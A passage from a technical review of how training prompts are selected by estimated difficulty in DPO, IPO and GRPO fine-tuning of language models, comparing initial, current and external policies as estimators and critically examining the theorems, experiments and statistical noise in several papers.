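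With right-or-wrong rewards, this measure is proportional to the pair count. The preference probability is 0.73 or 0.27 when exactly one answer is correct and 0.5 otherwise, so the variance is about 0.053 × 2p(1−p). The variance is highest for prompts that the policy solves half the time, whereas the average reward keeps rising as prompts get easier, so choosing prompts by variance gives a different training set from choosing them by average reward.

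Guo and colleagues define the variance under the current policy, using DPO's implied rewards, and prove that the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. Read literally, this bound fails at the first update, when π_θ equals π_ref. All implied rewards are then equal and the variance is zero, yet training on pairs labelled by a separate reward model still changes the policy. Even where the bound holds, a high variance doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

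In practice, they measure the variance once, using five answers from the initial policy and a fixed reward model. A second theorem covers this version by adding error terms for inaccurate rewards and for changes in the policy. The policy term is six times the total variation distance (which ranges from 0 to 1) between the old and new distributions of answer pairs. A distance of just over 0.04 makes this term larger than 0.25, the highest possible variance. The theorem therefore offers little support for using old measurements once the policy has changed noticeably, and the case for doing so rests on experiments.

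| Policy and prompts | Highest-variance half | Random half | Lowest-variance half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

These are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. High-variance prompts did best every time, but with 805 questions the standard error is up to about 1.7 points, so the gains on UltraFeedback are small compared with the noise. On two other datasets, and with reward models of three sizes, selecting prompts by variance scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than selecting those with the largest gap between two rewards.

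The most striking result came from UltraFeedback's original labels, which the paper describes as human, although GPT-4 produced them. Training Llama on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set. Variance measured on the initial policy was evidently good enough to find useful prompts. The experiment didn't include a run that remeasured it during training.

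### When a different policy writes the answers

Preference data often come from an older checkpoint or another model. GRPO needs importance weights to correct for this, but DPO can do without them in an ideal case. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) consider sampling answers from policies that give every possible answer some probability. They prove that DPO's best policy is the same for all such sampling policies if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

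A noisy checker can satisfy this condition. Suppose it passes one answer 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the trainer forms a pair whenever one passes and the other fails. The first answer then wins with odds of (0.8 × 0.6) to (0.4 × 0.2), or 6 to 1. The sampling policy's probabilities of writing each answer cancel out of these odds, and odds of this form always fit a Bradley–Terry model. A different sampling policy would change the number of pairs but not the best policy.

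Human preferences seldom fit the model so neatly, and then the sampling policy affects the result even with unlimited data. This is easiest to see in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss. Chen and colleagues give its solution, which in the notation used here is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( W(y)/β ),

where W(y) is the probability that people prefer y to an answer from the sampling policy. If all that matters is correctness, with ties split evenly, W is 1 − p/2 for a correct answer and (1−p)/2 for an incorrect one. The difference is always 1/2, so the sampling policy's success probability p again has no effect.

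Suppose there are three answers: an excellent one, a decent one and a bad one. People prefer the excellent answer to the decent one 60% of the time, and prefer either of them to the bad one 90% of the time. The difference in W between the excellent and the decent answer is 0.1 times the probability that the sampling policy writes one of these two. Comparisons with the bad answer don't contribute to the difference, because both beat it equally often. If the sampling policy writes one of the two better answers 10% of the time, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the excellent answer's probability to the decent one's by 1.1. At 40% the factor is 1.5, and at 85% it is 2.3. Training on comparisons with a stronger policy's answers therefore helps the model make finer distinctions, but it also concentrates probability on the best answer sooner.

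Some losses depend on the sampling policy even when a checker supplies the labels. Sarangi and Sinha study losses with one part that contrasts successes with failures and another that imitates the successes. If each answer is always right or always wrong, the ideal solution is π⁺, the distribution of the sampling policy's correct answers, and the contrastive part adds nothing. The model then succeeds every time, but it gives correct answers in the same proportions as the sampling policy did.

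When answers succeed with different probabilities, the contrast can help, and its best form depends on the sampling policy. The researchers compare a loss that uses probability ratios to the sampling policy, as DPO does with its reference, with one that uses plain probabilities. They prove that, for single-step decisions, the ratio version does at least as well as the plain one if the sampling policy favours better answers, and the plain version does at least as well if the policy favours worse ones.

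The experiment used a search task and started from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of one model. DPO lowered the expected reward from 0.530 to 0.490 at the early checkpoint and raised it from 0.631 to 0.651 at the late one. The ratio version of the combined loss did much better, reaching 0.684 at the early checkpoint and 0.723 at the late one. Each checkpoint both supplied the answers and served as the starting model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pairs' quality from that of the model's quality.

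### When the policy writes its own data repeatedly

Many developers repeat preference training, using the latest policy to generate the next set of answers. They may also replace the reference policy with a newer copy. Chen and colleagues analyse a process in which a share λ of the answers comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed one. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how closely the reference follows the current policy.

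If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can oscillate without settling. If they form a consistent ranking with strict differences, the policy tends to concentrate on the top answer, more strongly as λ/(β(1−α)) grows. If the reference fully follows the current policy, the policy collapses onto that answer completely. A fixed reference, fewer answers from the current policy and a stronger penalty make training more stable.

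To check this, they built preference tables for four answers per prompt from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and simulated 3,000 rounds on each table. The 118 circular tables tended to oscillate more as the settings became more aggressive, and the 4,924 ranked tables lost variety. The simulation confirms the mathematics on realistic preferences, but it can't show how quickly a real model would collapse, because it updated four probabilities directly and trained no language model.

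The same equations give a milder result for right-or-wrong answers, where replacing the reference policy changes the success rate but replacing the policy that writes the answers does not. After each round of IPO, the log-odds of success are 1/(2β) higher than under the reference policy. With β = 0.5 and a fixed reference, the success rate on the invented prompt rises from 0.10 to 0.23 and stays there. If the trainer replaces the reference after every round, the rate rises to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86, while the correct answers keep the same relative probabilities.

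## Which estimate trains better models

Filtering can exclude a prompt from training entirely, so the effect of which policy measures the success rate should be easiest to see in models trained on filtered prompts. Few experiments change only that policy. The most direct is *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, in which Bae, Hong and colleagues compared filtering one model's training prompts by the success rate of the current policy, the initial policy or an external model.

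### A theory about one policy and an algorithm about another

In the paper's theory, p is the success probability under the initial policy, which is also the reference policy in the KL penalty. Bae and colleagues ask how far the optimal policy lies from this starting point. With a binary reward, the distance is

KL( π_ref ‖ π* ) = log( 1 − p + p·e^(1/β) ) − p/β.

This distance multiplied by β is the most that training can add to the prompt's score (reward minus KL penalty), so a prompt with a larger distance leaves more room for improvement. Bae and colleagues state that the distance is at least p(1−p)/(2β²). This bound is largest at p = 0.5, and they conclude that prompts of medium difficulty are the most useful.

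The proof assumes a very large β, and the bound isn't exact even then. Whenever p is between 0.5 and 1, the true distance is smaller than the supposed minimum. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.5, for instance, the distance is 0.43 and the bound is 0.50. For filtering, it matters more that the peak moves as β shrinks. The exact distance is largest at

p = β − 1/( e^(1/β) − 1 ),

which is 0.34 for β = 0.5 and 0.04 for β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. With a penalty that weak, the theory favours prompts that the initial policy almost never solves.

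The algorithm instead filters prompts by the current policy's pass rate, measured at each step on 16 rollouts per prompt. Two arguments support using the current policy. First, the algorithm replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current model at the start of each iteration. The two policies are the same at that moment, so the formula applies to the current policy's success probability. Second, and independently of the theorem, GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, which depend on the policy that generated the group.

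Once the current policy moves away from the reference, the theorem no longer justifies the filter. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy solves the invented geometry prompt with probability 0.45. When the current policy reaches 0.40, its reward variance is 0.24, almost the maximum, so the online filter ranks the prompt among the best. But if the relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the incorrect answers haven't changed, the distance from the current to the optimal policy has fallen from 0.29 to 0.005, and there is almost nothing left to gain. If the reference stayed fixed for the whole run, a literal reading of the theorem would favor measuring each prompt once, under the initial policy, but in the experiments that method did no better than using no filter.

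### Online and offline filters on one 3B model

Bae and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,107 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They then ran GRPO for 256 steps on eight A100 GPUs, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The offline filters removed prompts with success rates outside the range 0.2 to 0.8, measured with either the fine-tuned model or the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Curation" only removes prompts, while "scheduling" also orders the rest by difficulty. The online filter kept drawing prompts until 16 of them had pass rates within its limits.

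| Selection of prompts | Policy that measured difficulty | Average on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter (plain GRPO) | None | 26.3% |
| Offline curation, 0.2–0.8 | Initial policy | 26.3% |
| Offline curation, 0.2–0.8 | External model | 28.4% |
| Offline scheduling, 0.2–0.8 | Initial policy | 26.7% |
| Offline scheduling, 0.2–0.8 | External model | 27.8% |
| Online, uniform groups removed | Current policy | 27.3% |
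| Online, 0.2–0.8 | Current policy | 29.8% |
| Online, 0.3–0.7 | Current policy | 30.1% |
| Online, a limit on one side only (six versions) | Current policy | 23.8–25.9% |

The fairest comparison uses the same limits, 0.2 and 0.8, for all three estimates. The current policy's measurements led to 29.8%, the external model's to 28.4% and the initial policy's to 26.3%.

All six online filters with a limit on only one side did worse than plain GRPO. Dropping only the prompts the model failed every time gave 24.9%, and dropping only those it solved every time gave 24.2%, yet dropping both gave 27.3%. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance between rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Chance could also explain much of the pattern. The standard error of one of these averages is roughly 1.5 to 2 points, even before counting variation between training runs. Solving three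 more AIME problems would raise the five-benchmark average by two points.

Some of the filters' gains may come from the design of the reward rather than from difficulty. The reward gave points for following a format and staying in English as well as for correctness, so sixteen wrong answers could earn slightly different rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would turn those small differences into full-sized advantages. Removing uniform groups also removes these updates.

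Online filtering selects groups of rollouts as well as prompts, because the model trains on the same rollouts used to filter the prompt. Suppose an offline filter used the exact current success probability and kept a prompt at 0.25. About 40% of that prompt's groups of 16 would have three or fewer correct answers, and the online filter with limits of 0.2 and 0.8 would reject all of them. Its lead over the offline filters therefore comes both from measuring difficulty with a better-matched policy and from removing groups that fell outside the limits by chance. A trainer could separate these effects by measuring each prompt with one set of rollouts and training on another.

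The final scores compare runs with equal numbers of updates but different numbers of rollouts. Plain GRPO generated 65,536 rollouts, while the online filters generated more and discarded some. Bae and colleagues also plotted validation accuracy against elapsed time, which includes the time spent generating discarded rollouts. Their filters still passed plain GRPO's best score sooner, although the narrowest band, 0.4–0.6, could make the whole run longer because few prompts qualified.

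On Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO scored 39.6% and the 0.3–0.7 filter scored 41.8%. That test didn't include the offline filters, so the comparison between measuring policies comes only from the 3B model.

### Four models rate the same batches

The external model's advantage over the policy's own starting point is surprising if the model being trained gives the best estimate of a prompt's difficulty. A figure in Bae and colleagues' paper suggests a reason. It shows the failure rates of four models on the batches assembled by the 0.2–0.8 online filter: the policy before, during and after GRPO, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

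The policy in training failed about half the time throughout, as the filter ensures. The initial policy failed more and more often on later batches, and so did the final policy, so the filter was choosing harder prompts as the model improved. The external model's failure rate was lower than the initial policy's and higher than the final policy's. Its ability on these prompts was therefore somewhere between the start and the end of the run, and its 0.2–0.8 band may have suited the policy better, on average, than a band fixed at the start. (The final policy had practised on these very batches, so its low failure rate partly reflects that.)

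The A*-PO experiments support the same idea, since Brantley and colleagues got better results when they raised the reference policy's pass rates to allow for expected progress. A stronger model's pass rates can roughly forecast those the trained model will reach, but only if the stronger model is ahead by about the right amount.

*AdaCuRL* (2025), a method that feeds a model prompts in order of difficulty, gave worse results when the model's own detailed difficulty estimates were replaced with those of a stronger external model. This may not conflict with the earlier finding, because a much stronger model may solve nearly everything that the trained model finds moderately hard, and then its success rates are little help in choosing which prompts to use next. But given both findings, an external model can't be recommended as a general rule.

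### When online rejection did worse

Cui, Yang and Zhu (*Learning-Zone Energy*, 2026) also compared offline and online filters but found a different ranking. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on MATH with eight rollouts per prompt. Each run took about 3.5 hours on eight Blackwell GPUs. The table gives average accuracy on DAPO-MATH, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
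| All prompts | 32.6% | 47.5% |
| Offline, never-solved prompts removed | 34.1% | 46.5% |
| Offline, always-solved prompts removed | 34.9% | 47.1% |
| Offline, both removed | 35.3% | 46.6% |
| Online rejection (Reinforce-Rej) | 29.4% | 42.5% |
| Random 40% of prompts | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Learning-Zone Energy, 40% of prompts | 37.9% | 50.0% |

All three offline filters improved on the baseline with the smaller model but scored slightly below it with the 7B model. Cui and colleagues nevertheless write that every offline filter improved on the baseline.

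Online rejection was the worst of these methods at both sizes, although it used the current policy. According to Cui and colleagues, it permanently removes a prompt the first time its group is uniform. A prompt whose success probability stayed at 0.10 would have an 82% chance of being removed within three visits. An offline filter has only one chance to remove the prompt, while DAPO's dynamic sampling can discard a uniform group at any visit but keeps the prompt in the dataset. The poor result is therefore stronger evidence against permanent removal than against measuring difficulty with the current policy.

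Learning-Zone Energy itself combines two policies. Each prompt's score is

E = (1 − p₀) · 4p(1−p) · (1 + 0.3m),

where p₀ is the initial policy's pass rate, p is the current one, and m is the difference between p and a running average of earlier pass rates. If we ignore m, the invented prompt, which rose from 0.10 to 0.40, scores 0.86. A prompt that fell from 0.90 to 0.40 scores 0.10. The factor 4p(1−p) contributed most in an ablation, but removing the initial policy's factor also lowered accuracy. The starting pass rate evidently added something that the current one didn't contain.

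The selection rule adds random noise from a standard Gumbel distribution to each prompt's score E and keeps the top 40%, which is equivalent to drawing prompts with weights of e^E. The invented prompt has a weight of 2.4, compared with 1 for a uniform group, so many uniform groups still enter the update if the code follows the published formula.

Learning-Zone Energy generates rollouts for every active prompt and saves computation only on the gradient updates. Cui and colleagues report a 36% saving, a figure that includes those rollouts but not the initial measurement. The scores are each run's best results on the test benchmarks at any point during training. Because AMC has only 40 problems and AIME only 30, each average also has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than the gap between Learning-Zone Energy and the baseline on the 7B model.

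### An adaptive baseline against a static one

Xu and Ding tested baselines instead of filters, comparing SPO's tracker with A*-PO's stored optimal value. They used the same model and training problems as in their comparison with GRPO, but only 256 rollouts and four updates per step. SPO did better on AIME 2025, where the models answered each problem 16 times. Xu and Ding attribute the difference to policy drift, since learning to use a tool takes the model far from its starting point.

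The earlier noise formula suggests when drift would matter. Suppose A*-PO stores 0.25 for a prompt. If the current policy's success probability is 0.40, the stale baseline adds about 9% to the gradient noise. If it has reached 0.95, the stale baseline makes the noise 11 times as large. So the explanation is plausible for a run in which many prompts go from hard to easy.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, though, because SPO and A*-PO also differ in their losses, the KL penalty and how they choose prompts. A cleaner test would have frozen SPO's tracker at its initial values and changed nothing else.

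Both methods' initial measurements take compute. Eight rollouts for each of the full dataset's 17,000 problems would come to 136,000 rollouts, about the number used in 530 steps of this ablation. Xu and Ding treat the compute for these measurements as shared with later runs.

### Better estimates, similar models

In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the widest range of estimates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a pool of 35,512 maths problems. Nearly every method used the same rule, which favours prompts with an estimated success probability near 0.5.

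Some estimates use no rollouts on the prompt itself. One is the chance of success that the model gives when prompted for it. Another uses entropy over the first 64 tokens of an answer, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A third compares the prompt's text with that of 256 other prompts the current policy has just attempted.

DARE's own estimate reuses old rollouts. It applies importance weights to the stored answers, to correct for changes in the policy, and takes the weighted share of correct ones. Suppose the initial policy solved the invented prompt once in eight attempts, and training has since made correct answers four times as likely and incorrect ones two-thirds as likely. The estimate is

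4 / ( 4 + 7 × 2/3 ) ≈ 0.46.

The raw pass rate is 0.125 and the true success probability is now 0.40. The method can't help when every stored answer is wrong, because the estimate is zero whatever the weights. It also keeps the weights between e^(−4) and e^4, and uses text similarity instead when a few answers dominate the average.

To check the estimates, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the selected prompts' pass rates were from 0.5 on average. With eight rollouts per prompt, the average distance would be about 0.14 because of sampling noise, even if every selected prompt had a success probability of exactly 0.5.

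| Estimate used to select prompts | Average distance from 0.5 | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.372 | 67.4% |
| Model's stated chance of success | 0.369 | 69.8% |
| Entropy | 0.312 | 69.0% |
| Stored rollouts, unweighted | 0.299 | 67.9% |
| MoPPS | 0.284 | 69.7% |
| Text similarity | 0.278 | 69.4% |
| Stored rollouts, reweighted (DARE) | 0.189 | 69.8% |
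| New rollouts from the current policy | 0.169 | Not reported |

Selecting prompts by the model's own judgement hit the target no better than random selection, yet the resulting model tied with DARE for the highest accuracy. The trained models all scored within 2.4 points of one another on a 500-problem test, where each score has a standard error of about two points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selecting prompts mainly speeds up training and adds little to the final result.

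The two rows with stored rollouts are the most informative about which policy to use. Without weights, the estimate describes a mixture of older policies, and with them it approximates the current one. The weighted version scored 1.9 points higher, a difference of nine or ten problems. This comparison almost isolates the effect of the weights, but the unweighted version assigns 0.5 to prompts with no history, while DARE estimates them from similar prompts. Other pairs of rows differ more. For example, the text-similarity and stated-chance runs filled half of each batch with old rollouts, whereas MoPPS used only new ones.

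The estimates differed more in speed. In a second comparison, where methods such as MoPPS kept their own training procedures, random selection took 118 steps to reach 67% on MATH-500. The stated-chance method took 102, text similarity with replay took 64, and DARE took 42. But step counts leave out work done between updates, such as attempting 256 reference prompts for text similarity. When Zhou and colleagues plotted accuracy against elapsed time, most methods that select by difficulty still improved faster than random selection.

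The complete DARE method reached 72.6% on MATH-500, but it also gives hard prompts more rollouts and hints, and rewards shorter answers on easy ones. A separate ablation on the 7B model lists much larger gains, including 7.2 points from the reweighted estimate. These gains can't be trusted because the GRPO baseline row looks like a copying error. Its scores are identical to those of the 1.5B model on all four benchmarks. It also lists a final MATH-500 score of 66.8%, while elsewhere in the paper the 7B model with random selection averages 72.2% over the whole run.

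### Null results, larger models and other subjects

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from training on synthetic logic problems in a fixed order of difficulty, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The models were medium-sized, and the experiments didn't include curricula that adapt to the model.

*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) kept the data, objective and training budget constant for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Whether training worked better from easy to hard or from hard to easy depended on the model, the task and the difficulty measure, so a comparison that used only one measure could have favored either order.

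Combining fixed and updated estimates may work better than using either alone. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes a method that uses both, tested on a 7B reasoning model. Removing the offline difficulty filter lowered the average on three maths benchmarks from 69.9% to 67.7%. Replacing the online filter with random filtering lowered it to 65.7%. However, the online measure isn't a success rate, and Zhou and colleagues group it with uncertainty-based estimates.

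Zhou and colleagues repeated their maths comparison on programming problems, using a 1.5B model. DARE scored highest on both HumanEval (46.9%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO) and MBPP (71.4%, compared with 69.3%). Text similarity, the most accurate of the existing estimates on maths, did worse than plain GRPO on both.

*QUBRIC* (2026) trains a 32B model, the largest in any of these studies, on open-ended tasks that a grader scores against written criteria. Its filter keeps tasks with a pass rate of 20–50% under the initial policy. Removing the filter lowered the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts by 6.8 points. A 10–30% band gave the weakest results of the bands tested, but it also cut the training set from about 8,000 examples to 3,500. These results are good evidence that an initial-policy filter can help a large model outside maths, although the 3B experiment found no effect from one. *QUBRIC*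 did not compare its filter with an online one.

### How large a difference these experiments could detect

The four main comparisons all used small or mid-sized models, and none reports the spread over repeated training runs.

| Experiment | Trained model | Training data | Rollouts spent on measuring difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | NuminaMath problems | Included in the time curves, but final scores compare equal updates |
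| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | MATH | Included at each step, except for the initial measurement |
| Xu and Ding | Qwen3-8B with Python | English part of DAPO | Initial eight per prompt treated as a shared cost |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35,512 maths problems | Included in the time curves, but not in step counts |

Scores can vary widely between runs. The spread over the 16 ThinkPrior runs of a single method implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 points on MATH500. If that were typical, a two-point difference between measuring policies would need about 40 runs of each to exceed two standard errors. The ThinkPrior runs were short, and longer ones probably vary less, but even with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each policy would need four or five runs.

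The 3.5-point gap between the current and initial policies in the 3B experiment is therefore suggestive. Two other results give it some support: the MoPPS variant with frozen estimates also did worse, and reweighting old rollouts towards the current policy helped in DARE. The 1.4-point gap between the current policy and the external model is too small to interpret. A stronger test would repeat every run and give each policy the same filter and the same total number of rollouts, including those used for measurement. It would also use a large enough model and long enough runs for the three success rates to diverge substantially.
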